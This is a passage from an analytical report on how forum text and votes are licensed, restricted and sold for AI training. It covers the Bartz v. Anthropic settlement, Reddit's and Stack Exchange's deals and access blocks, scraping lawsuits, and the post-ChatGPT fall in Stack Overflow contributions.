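Neither list is close to complete, since Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of content licensing deals at about 280 by April 2026. Most deals have little to do with preferences. The list of 73 deals includes 26 for news, 16 for images and 15 for academic work, none of which normally comes with votes that compare one reply to another. User-generated content, the category that includes forums, accounts for 14.

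### The price of a book in Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest publicly known payment for text settled a lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a group of authors sued the company for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which requires no permission under US copyright law, and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. He did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

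That single settlement is more than twice the total of all the licensing deals for which Jia and colleagues found amounts. The $3,000 per book mostly reflects the risk of going to trial, rather than a book's value to a lab. A US court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone has wilfully infringed, so Anthropic settled for four times the minimum. At the maximum, it would have owed more than $70 billion.

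The price of a book for training can therefore vary widely. Under Alsup's ruling, a lab could buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars and scan it. Anthropic paid $3,000 a title after using pirated copies, and a HarperCollins licence costs $5,000. A lab might reasonably choose the licence because one trial judge's view of fair use does not bind other courts, and because a publisher can supply clean files without a legal dispute. The licence is in large part insurance against lawsuits. The same is probably true of some forum licences, so a rise in their price could mean that labs are more afraid of lawsuits, not that the text has become more useful.

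The settlement does little for people who write on forums. It covered books whose copyright had been registered in time, and hardly anyone registers a forum post. Without registration, a US author generally can't claim the fixed damages that made Anthropic's possible bill so large.

### Reddit's licences in its accounts

Because Reddit is a listed company, its accounts give an unusually clear view of what a forum earns from data. In its 2024 listing filing, Reddit valued its data-licensing contracts at $203 million in total over two to three years, and expected to record at least $66.4 million of that as revenue in 2024. Jia and colleagues make the common error of treating the total as money already received when they write that Reddit "banked" $203 million by early 2024.

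Since then, Reddit has reported licensing under "other revenue", which also includes smaller items such as subscriptions, so the figures below are upper limits on licensing revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, other revenue was $43 million out of a total of $805 million, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). In the third quarter, it rose to $48 million out of $895 million, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). Other revenue had grown by 35% in a year, but advertising had grown by 54%, so other revenue's share of the total fell over that year from about 6% to just over 5%.

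Investors care about licences even though these sums are modest. On 22 July 2026, according to TMTPost's *Reddit跌超10%，据报考虑终止谷歌对其平台的访问权限*, Reddit's leaders were considering whether to end Google's access to the platform while the two companies negotiated a renewal. Reddit's shares fell by more than 10% at one point that day. Eight days later Reddit published its quarterly results without announcing any new licence, and the next day the shares fell by 21%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public.

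The dispute was more about traffic than the fee. Google now shows AI-written summaries above its search results, and a reader who finds the answer there doesn't need to visit Reddit. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said, "People don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*). The Straits Times reported that, in its negotiations, Reddit wanted chatbots to name it as the source of an answer and direct people to the site.

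By a rough calculation, Reddit could lose as much from falling search traffic as it earns from the Google deal, which brings in about $15 million a quarter. Huffman told Fischer that the app and logged-in users account for over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, which leaves at most 20% for everyone else, including most people who arrive from a search engine. A fifth of the third quarter's advertising revenue is about $170 million, so losing 9% of that to AI summaries would cancel Google's fee. Reddit said in October that search traffic had fallen "meaningfully" and that daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Ending the licence might not bring the readers back, because Google might summarise Reddit's pages anyway or send it even fewer visitors.

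The outcome of the talks is not public. When Reddit presented its third-quarter results on 29 October, Fischer reported that it would continue to license content, but the only agreements with Google and OpenAI she mentioned were from 2024. Reddit also announced that it would become a mostly logged-in site, partly to stop unauthorised copying. It is trying to make its text more excludable, which should strengthen its bargaining position with any lab that still wants the text. Three weeks later, ykevinzhang still listed charging more aggressively for data as one way Reddit could recover.

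### What the contracts cover

A licence can grant a right to train models on an archive, a right to show current posts in a chatbot or search engine, or both. Google announced in February 2024 that its agreement with Reddit would let it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content, which it would receive in real time through a structured interface. OpenAI and Reddit presented their agreement that May mainly as a way to bring Reddit's posts into ChatGPT. Some of Google's agreements with news publishers seem to have started with display rights. According to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026), Google was seeking broader permissions from publishers in June 2026, including permission to train on their work.

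A lab that has trained a model on ten years of posts keeps what the model learned after the licence runs out, unless the contract obliges it to retire the model. An archive is therefore hard to sell twice to the same buyer. At renewal, a platform can still charge for new posts and the right to quote them, because a chatbot that answers questions about this week's software update needs this week's posts. Over time, platforms will probably earn less from their archives and more from new posts. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, stressed both when she described its content to Fischer as "extremely vast and fresh".

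This shift is a mixed blessing for alignment. A lab that wants votes to train a reward model doesn't need a live feed. It can do a lot with old votes, because a proof that was clear in 2014 is still clear. If platforms design their licences around search and chatbots, the lab may have to pay for a continuous service when it only wants one copy of the archive.

It is unclear whether the large contracts include votes. Stack Overflow advertised user feedback as part of its paid interface, but Google wrote only that it would get "enhanced signals" from Reddit to help it understand the content, without explaining what they were. Reddit's standard interface supplies a score with each comment, so a buyer would probably receive the votes unless the contract excluded them. A buyer that receives scores may still not be allowed to build a reward model from them. Google and Reddit have not published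 their agreement or said whether it allows this, whether Google must delete its copies when the agreement ends, or whether Google may use Reddit's text to produce further training data with its own model.

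## Access restrictions and who is shut out

A platform can charge for its archive only while labs can't easily get the same text for free. Since 2023, Reddit, Stack Exchange and many other sites have restricted access with requests to crawlers, contract terms, technical blocks and paid interfaces. These methods differ greatly in force, and some keep out academics, archivists and small search engines as well as AI companies.

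### What each restriction can enforce

A site uses a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. It can tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay out by naming GPTBot and disallowing every page, but the crawler can ignore the instruction. When the publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, a US judge likened the file to a "keep off the grass" sign (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). On that view, robots.txt does not control access, so ignoring it does not break the US law against bypassing access controls.

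A robots.txt request carries more weight in the European Union. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that EU law lets companies mine any text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable way, and that providers of general-purpose AI models must respect these opt-outs. But on a forum, the platform writes robots.txt, while the contributors usually hold the copyright. It is legally unsettled whether the platform's setting counts as the rightholder's decision.

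Training crawlers mostly comply with robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profit web archive Common Crawl did so. Programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question are less consistent. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) asked commercial models about pages on servers that the researchers controlled. Anthropic's program almost always requested robots.txt first. The researchers saw no such request from OpenAI's or xAI's programs, which therefore could not have followed the file. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person starts the request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' chats, text from a site that blocked only the training crawler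 can still enter the training data through those chats.

Terms of service can make distinctions that robots.txt can't, such as allowing search engines and academic projects but not AI training. But they don't prevent copying, and *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) observes that most crawlers ignore them. To enforce them, the platform has to discover the copying, sue, and persuade a court that the terms bound the scraper. If it can do that, the scraper can't plead fair use against the breach of contract claim, as it could against a copyright owner's claim.

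Technical blocks include logins, limits on the number of requests, and puzzles and browser tests that distinguish people from programs. They stop simple scrapers and raise costs for determined ones. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's program identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent its requests from more than a thousand networks, which makes it hard to single out. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, caught the AI search company Perplexity using similar methods in August 2025 on sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. A block can also have legal force, because US law generally prohibits bypassing a measure that effectively controls access to copyrighted work. But a block doesn't limit what someone does with the text after getting in.

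A paid interface lets a platform identify its customers, count their requests and cut them off. Once the platform has delivered the data, its control over them depends on the contract. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* says that partners who lose access must retrain their models without the data. This is a strong condition, but a platform would find it hard to check whether a lab had complied. Platforms usually introduce paid interfaces together with other restrictions that remove free copies of the data.

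### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* is the best-known attempt to measure the change, though its data end in April 2024. Longpre and colleagues studied the websites behind three open collections of training text: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each collection, 3,950 in all after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 drawn at random from the domains that all three shared. For these roughly 14,000 domains, they recovered monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service, going back to 2016, from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

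Between April 2023 and April 2024, 5% or more of all tokens in C4 became fully restricted by robots.txt. For the largest and best-maintained sources in C4, the figure was 28% or more. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise in restrictions.

These percentages describe what websites now ask for, and anyone who already has C4, a copy of the web from April 2019, can keep that text. Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as fully restricted if it shut out any one of several AI companies and archives. Among the largest C4 sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Some of this unevenness was accidental, since about 4.5% of websites disallowed crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but omitted the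 one it uses.

The 45% figure for terms of service is less precise, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and it includes general bans on crawling. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

More recent audits cover different websites and use different definitions, so they update the picture without extending the same series.

| Audit | Date | Websites | Share restricting AI |
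|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources of training text | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Random sources of training text | 3.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (GPTBot only) | September 2025 | 1,000 most visited | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (GPTBot only) | September 2025 | One million most visited | 10.6% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five European countries' domains | 0.7% to 3.8%, depending on the country |

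Most of the web is still open to AI crawlers, and the closures are concentrated among large sites. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025, but none of the later audits measured this.

Lawenda also found that settings switched on by default by website software or hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Such defaults reached 60–95% of a vendor's sites, whereas settings that owners had to switch on themselves reached at most 2.1%. Forum contributors have no setting to change, because one robots.txt file covers everyone's posts. Votes on written answers also come from a few very large forums, so the decisions of two companies matter more for preference data than any average.

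### Stack Exchange and its data dump

Stack Exchange had promised more openness than most platforms. Contributors publish under the Creative Commons CC BY-SA licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell their posts if they credit the author, keep the same licence and add no further restrictions. Every quarter the company uploaded a copy of the network's public data, including vote counts, to the Internet Archive. A lab or a student could download this "data dump" and turn it into preference pairs without scraping the site.

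On 28 March 2023 the company switched off the upload without announcing it. In *The data dump diversion*, jlericson recounts that a user noticed in early June that the new file was missing. Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, then explained that management had stopped the dump while it worked out how to prevent companies that build language models from misusing the data. The news came out during a moderators' strike over another AI policy. Within days, the company promised to resume the uploads, acknowledging that academics and other individuals needed them.

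Stack Exchange went further in a second attempt in July 2024. It stopped uploading its data dump to the Internet Archive, where the last upload dated from April, and moved the dump behind a login on its own sites. According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, downloaders now had to accept that the file was for "projects that do not include training a large language model". Anyone who passed it on for such training could lose access to future dumps. Reward models are usually language models too, so the wording seems to rule out the use of votes described earlier, and it contains no exception for universities.

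Users objected that CC BY-SA forbids additional restrictions. The company might reply that its condition applies only to the download service and does not change the posts' licence, since the only stated penalty is losing later downloads. But then the condition does little to control the text, because anyone who gets a copy from someone else has agreed to nothing beyond CC BY-SA. In December 2024, one user pointed out that new dumps were still reaching the Internet Archive.

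That month Stack Exchange also changed its robots.txt file from a list of unwelcome crawlers to a list of welcome ones. A director of engineering who posts as elo announced that the company would tell any crawler not on Cloudflare's list of verified bots to stay off the whole site. Users replied that dishonest scrapers would ignore the file and that small search engines that build their own index would suffer. A colleague of elo's compared the change to a "no solicitation" sign and said it would at least let the company tell who was ignoring it.

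Stack Overflow has given three main reasons for these measures. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in 2023 that platforms need payment from AI companies to reinvest in their communities. Staff also complain that labs use posts without giving the writers the credit the licence requires. And scraping puts a load on the servers. In one hour in December 2024, unverified bots made about 984,000 of the 3.88 million requests to the site.

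The last reason is an argument for blocking scrapers, but also for an open data dump, since someone who can download everything in one file has less reason to request millions of pages. The complaint about credit is fair, although jlericson doubts that charging for data is the right answer, because several chatbots could already cite their sources. Payment best explains why the company would restrict the dump. Elo denied that the change to robots.txt was meant to help sales, but Stack Overflow describes blocks and limits on archives as ways to turn violators into "trusted customers and partners".

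### Reddit: from interface fees to lawsuits

Reddit's posts never carried an open licence, so the company had more freedom to restrict access to them. In 2023 it began charging heavy users of its API $0.24 for every 1,000 requests. Volunteers who ran popular apps and moderation bots lost access, and moderators closed many of the site's forums in protest. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an independent archive that academics had used to download Reddit data in bulk.

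In the summer of 2024 Reddit blocked most automated crawlers unless their operators had an agreement with the company. A year later, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), it stopped the Wayback Machine from crawling most of its pages because AI companies could scrape the archived copies. This block also affects people who aren't training models. Longpre and colleagues, for example, could reconstruct eight years of changes to websites' rules only because the Wayback Machine had kept old versions.

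Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic claimed to have stopped. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, and it sued under California law for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to its servers, interference with its agreements with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Her order settles only which court will hear the case. Its statements in Reddit's favor, including one that the user agreement binds Anthropic, rest on Reddit's own allegations.

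In the second suit, from October 2025, Reddit accuses three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of copying its posts from Google, which can show them in its search results. Reddit (2025) alleges that the firms accessed almost three billion pages of search results containing its material in two weeks of July 2025. Perplexity is also a defendant because it allegedly used such data for its answers. It argues that merely buying scraped data does not break the law against bypassing access controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

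In late July 2026 a federal judge in New York let Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that the judge accepted SearchGuard, Google's system for telling people from bots, as a measure that controls access. He dismissed Reddit's claim under a related provision on protecting copyright owners' rights. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that SearchGuard can block bots but can't control how anyone uses the text afterwards. The case was still pending in November.

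Another judge had reached a different result on the same system earlier that month. A federal judge in California dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners of the content in the search results. Google may file again. The courts have therefore not settled whether a platform can use this law to protect text that belongs to its users.

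Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, sees such lawsuits as attempts to put toll booths on the open web that are aimed at AI companies but lock out everyone else too. Reddit would answer that a licence is worth little if a buyer can get the same posts from a scraping firm. It also argues that scrapers ignore its users' privacy choices. The privacy argument has some force, because a platform can require a licensed customer to delete posts that users have withdrawn, but can't require this of a scraper it can't identify.

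### Really Simple Licensing

Sites can use robots.txt only to specify which crawlers may visit which pages. Longpre and colleagues proposed that sites should be able to control how people use their text, for instance by permitting search but not commercial AI. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies, is designed to allow this. The site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence file, which lists the permitted uses and their terms. The terms can include free use with credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the text in an answer.

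A collective organisation can negotiate for many sites at once, much as the American societies ASCAP and BMI collect royalties for songwriters. This could make small payments practical for sites that no lab would bother to negotiate with. But the money would go to the platform, as it has in most large deals so far.

According to CJR, no major AI company had committed to honouring the standard by October 2025. A crawler that ignores robots.txt can also ignore a licence attached to it, so the standard needs labs to cooperate, technical measures to block those that don't pay, or a law to make the terms binding. Reddit's support for the standard suggests it doesn't think private deals are enough, even though it has two of the best-known ones.

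### Does closure hurt open research more than large labs?

Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial interests "secondary victims" of the conflict between websites and AI companies. The argument applies to alignment research because researchers built open preference datasets from forum archives that the platforms have now closed to that use. Large labs can buy a licence or already hold copies, but universities can't afford licences. Restrictions aimed at commercial labs would then leave those labs with less competition and less outside scrutiny.

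Open research depends on forums less than it once did. The Stanford dataset came from Reddit, and several groups made preference pairs from Stack Exchange's dumps, but an AI judge labelled the preference pairs for Tülu 3. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons by human annotators, under a licence that allows anyone to use and share them, even commercially. That is far fewer than the 15 million pairs in WorldPM, but the annotators were judging a chatbot's replies, which makes each pair more relevant to how an assistant should behave. A weakness of relying on donated data is that the donor decides what to collect and can stop providing it.

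The archives are only partly closed. Stack Exchange can't withdraw the CC BY-SA licence from dumps it has already released, so everything up to April 2024, including votes, remains available to anyone who follows the licence. This is most of what a researcher could want for training a reward model, since old votes remain useful. Copies of Reddit are on weaker legal ground because its users never granted the public a licence. In both cases, researchers lose recent data, which they would need to study, for instance, how people's standards for a good answer have changed since chatbots became common.

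Large labs have an advantage in the data they already hold. Jlericson noted in 2023 that Stack Exchange had stopped its data dump a year and a half too late to affect ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021. Google and OpenAI have since bought licences from both Stack Exchange and Reddit. But the advantage doesn't extend to every large lab, as Reddit's suit against Anthropic shows. Robots.txt files also disallow OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of any competitor.

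Blocks on Common Crawl are a more serious problem for universities, since few run their own crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational text made from Common Crawl. By August 2025, websites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the collection's pre-2024 tokens. A group that downloaded the old collection still has the text, but nobody can make an equally broad new one while obeying the blocks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no drop in quality, however. The share of text that passed the collection's test for educational value rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

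Universities have some access to restricted text. Reddit has offered academics data through an application programme, and Stack Overflow says that platforms should not restrict legitimate academic research. EU copyright law also lets research organisations mine text for scientific purposes if they have lawful access to it, and rightholders can't opt out. But permission to study data usually doesn't include permission to publish it. If one university builds a reward model from restricted votes and can't release them, a second university has to apply for the same data before it can check the result. Stack Exchange's download condition is also hard to reconcile with its stated support for academics, because it prohibits training a language model for any purpose.

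A research group that can't use new forum votes could pay for its own comparisons. At one to ten dollars a label and one label per pair, a set the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost $40,000 to $400,000. That is a lot for a university, but a large grant could cover it, unlike a licence on the scale of Google's with Reddit. New comparisons would probably also suit most alignment experiments better than licensed forum data, because the group could choose the questions, recruit the people it wanted and publish all their answers.

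## Whether contributors go on contributing

A licence for a forum's archive mostly covers text that people wrote before any lab offered money for it. New posts will continue only if people keep asking, answering and voting, mostly for no pay. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) note in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* that old data is enough for many uses of AI, but that models need a steady supply of new data where the subject keeps changing. For example, votes on a proof keep their value, but old votes on how to use a programming library may favour an answer that no longer works.

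A shrinking forum can lose preference pairs faster than it loses posts. A question with four answers can yield six pairs, a question with two answers can yield one, and a question with only one answer yields none. If questions that used to get four answers now get two, the forum has lost half its answers and five-sixths of its possible pairs.

### Stack Overflow's questions since 2014

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the network's public query tool. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these figures:

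| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The tool leaves out deleted questions, and older months have had more time for deletions, so the real fall is probably steeper. Counts for recent months also depend on when the query is run. For June 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported 1,076 questions in August, while Cornelißen's count in October was 1,705. These differences are far too small to change the trend.

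Between March 2014 and November 2022, the monthly count of questions fell by 47%, or about 7% a year. It then fell by 99% in less than four years, or about 71% a year. The earlier decline was uneven. According to PPC Land, the site received more than two million questions in every year from 2013 to 2017, and the annual total then dropped by 28% between 2020 and 2022. If questions had kept falling at the 2020 to 2022 rate, the site would still have received roughly 58,000 in September 2026.

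People have blamed the decline in contributions on chatbots that answer the questions instead, strict moderation that drove users away long before 2022, and resentment at the sale of posts. Only the resentment would mean that the data market had reduced its own supply.

### Chatbots as a substitute

The best-designed study of the early fall is by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were mathematics forums, since the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at advanced mathematics. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. They fitted this equation to weekly posts from January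 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts on site p in week t) = α_p + λ_t + β × Treated

α_p is the site's usual level of activity, and λ_t captures whatever affected all five sites that week. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more Stack Overflow changed than the others.

Weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by a third within six months, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, the drop averaged 15% over the six months and reached 25% by the end, as people gradually took up ChatGPT. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too.

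Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which models have the most training text, as would be expected if people were using ChatGPT instead of posting. Newcomers and people with more than 100 previous posts cut back by similar amounts, and votes per post hardly changed, so ChatGPT was not just replacing duplicate posts by beginners.

The study also helps rule out resentment as the cause of the early fall. Its data end just before the moderators' strike of June 2023 and a year before Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI. The company that owns Stack Overflow also owns three of the four comparison sites, so anger at the company should have reduced posting on those sites too.

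The questions that remained were less routine. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while novel questions, many of which combined niche areas of expertise, had reached 40.9% of posts seven months later. A model may therefore learn more from each remaining post, but the number of novel questions has since fallen. The site averaged about 66,000 questions a month in 2023, of which 40.9% would be about 27,000 novel questions. In September 2026 it received only 969 questions in total.

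### Moderation before 2022

Stack Overflow's moderators and experienced users close unclear or duplicate questions. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Behnam Bastani, who runs an AI company, describes "years of gatekeeping and moderator friction". Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, agrees that people had long complained about closed questions, but says they kept using the site and that AI killed it.

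The figures fit Schmalbach's view better. Moderation may well explain much of the slow decline before 2022, but not why the decline became about ten times faster after ChatGPT's release, unless the rules also became much harsher then.

But the two causes probably reinforce each other. Before 2022, a programmer whose question was closed, for example as a duplicate, had few other places to ask it. Now a chatbot will answer it in seconds. A friendlier site might have kept more people. *Good Question! The Effect of Positive Feedback on Contributions* reports that Burtch and colleagues found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities and attributed the difference to stronger social ties there.

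The strict rules that drove newcomers away from Stack Exchange may also have helped maintain its shared standard. That standard seems to make the site's votes better training data than Reddit's or Quora's.

### Newcomers and experts

A forum needs new regulars, and most start by asking a basic question. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, who followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. They grouped the sites by how easily a machine could produce the knowledge and how easily a user could check it. They compared how each group changed after ChatGPT's release, and repeated the test with false release dates to check that they weren't measuring an older trend. The table shows the share of newcomers who were still active a year later.

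| Sites | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

Du and colleagues describe larger losses where a machine can more easily reproduce the knowledge. The losses follow that gradient in percentage points, but in relative terms the two code-heavy sites lost about twice as much as the others, and the other two groups hardly differ from each other.

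Among people with ten or more recorded interactions on the code-heavy sites, retention fell only from 57.7% to 54.1%, which the researchers do not consider significant. But even with stable retention, the core shrinks if nobody replaces those who leave. If both figures are yearly rates, a core of 100 regulars used to lose 42 people a year and now loses 46. Even if every newcomer who stays becomes a regular, replacing those losses used to take about 370 newcomers and now takes about 765. On the Data Science site, the connected core fell from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024.

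Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established contributors tended to leave first, but after 2022 high-reputation users left at an increasing rate, which steadily narrowed the gap between the two groups. Ching attributes this to "signal compression", meaning that writing an expert-looking answer no longer shows that its author is an expert, because anyone can produce one with a chatbot.

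This explanation is plausible, but records of who left can't establish why. An expert might leave because too few interesting questions arrive, or because of how the company behaves. Ching's result is also compatible with Du's, because Ching studied high-reputation users of the network's largest site, while Du and colleagues counted anyone with ten interactions on much smaller sites. If Ching is right, forum votes may become less informative, because the people best able to spot subtle errors are leaving faster.

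The seven sites also allow a rough test of whether resentment explains the decline, because they all have the same owner. By 2025, activity on the code-heavy sites had fallen by around 80% from its 2020 peak, and on Cooking and Travel by about 40%. Anger at the company could account for part of the decline they share, but it would explain the difference only if programmers were much angrier than cooks and travellers. That is possible, but chatbots' skill at code is a simpler explanation.

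### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, a day after the September figure spread on the forum Hacker News, Stack Overflow published a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the post at length. The company's senior vice-president of community wrote that critics had mistaken "a change in how people access knowledge" for the disappearance of the knowledge and the company. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The post added that the site's content trains AI models and that the company sells a knowledge product to businesses.

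This is a fair defence of the company and its archive. People may read a Stack Overflow answer through a chatbot without knowing it, and the number of new questions doesn't measure that use. But the reply doesn't explain where new answers will come from. One idea in it is Stack Overflow for Agents, a beta service where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions. Agents' reports of whether some code ran could be useful, but they would not record which explanation people preferred.

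Neither the reply, as quoted by Slashdot, nor chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar's interview with ITPro gives Stack Overflow's licensing revenue. Chandrasekar named Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft as data partners without saying what they pay. Stack Overflow can keep earning money from its archive for a while after people stop posting, but PPC Land doubts that the remaining flow of new posts is worth much as a data product.

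### The strike and the deletions

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyal members try voice for longer before they leave. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to the 2023 strike, using 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and 14 interviews.

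The company had previously banned AI-generated content on Stack Overflow, and *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement had a net score of 5,249 upvotes, the highest ever on the policy forum. At the end of May 2023, the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging such content, then published a policy that conflicted with the private version. From 5 June until early August, moderators stopped closing posts and handling flags, and 125 of them signed the strike letter.

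Wu and colleagues traced much of the anger to grievances older than ChatGPT. Contributors felt that the company had stopped consulting them, communicated poorly, and treated a moderator badly in 2019. The newer grievances were the flood of poor AI-written answers, the lack of credit when models use people's posts, and the missing data dump.

The strike is weak evidence that selling data drives contributors away. The strikers mainly wanted to keep machine-written text off the site, which would also have made the archive more valuable to labs. Their objection over the data dump was that the company was closing off knowledge they had meant to be free. Many contributors who object to a platform having exclusive control of their posts may not object to a lab using those posts.

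Hirschman placed strikes on the border between voice and exit, because strikers withdraw their work to be heard. Their threat is stronger if they have somewhere else to go. Some contributors did move to the alternative sites Codidact and TopAnswers, but Wu and colleagues conclude that communities need alternatives that work well enough to make leaving a credible threat. They also recommend binding commitments to give contributors a say, so that a platform can't withdraw a concession once a protest has ended. The company's promise to resume the data dump, for example, held in full for only about a year.

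The protests of May 2024 were more directly about licensing. After Stack Overflow announced its partnership with OpenAI, some contributors deleted their answers or replaced them with gibberish, citing the OpenAI and Google deals. Others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. Moderators reversed many of the edits.

Someone who leaves a forum only stops adding new posts. These contributors also tried to remove what they had already written, which was close to impossible because openly licensed copies already existed. The deletions were more effective as protest, because other users and journalists could see them. Scholtz and colleagues call them data poisoning, but people who fill an answer with the letter h are mostly trying to withhold it from a model, not to change how the model behaves.

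Scholtz and colleagues also examined reactions to four company announcements about AI. The OpenAI announcement had the lowest net score, −1,065 after about 56,000 views. From 328 responses, they analysed 81 by users with more than 1,000 reputation points. They classified 99% of reactions about compensation and 98% of those about credit as negative. One comment, with a net score of 314, asked what contributors got for curating a giant company's data.

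The anger came from people who do much of the site's work. It is hard to say how common it was, because people who comment on an unpopular announcement are not typical of a site with 25 million users. Scholtz and colleagues say they can't make causal inferences about the decline in participation.

Resentment could explain more of the later decline than of the earlier one. Questions had already fallen by 41% in 2023, before the OpenAI deal. They fell by another 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Contributors who felt exploited may have sped up the decline, but chatbots also improved a lot in those years. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare contributors who learned that a lab was using their work with similar contributors who did not.

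### A natural experiment with photographs

In August 2020, Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free, released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that anyone could use to train commercial AI. Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not.

Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% less each month. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly. People with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The photographers did not post less on Instagram, so they were withdrawing from Unsplash rather than photography. The researchers estimated that opening the whole catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the rate of new uploads. New uploads also became about 30% less novel, mostly because the mix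 of contributors had changed.

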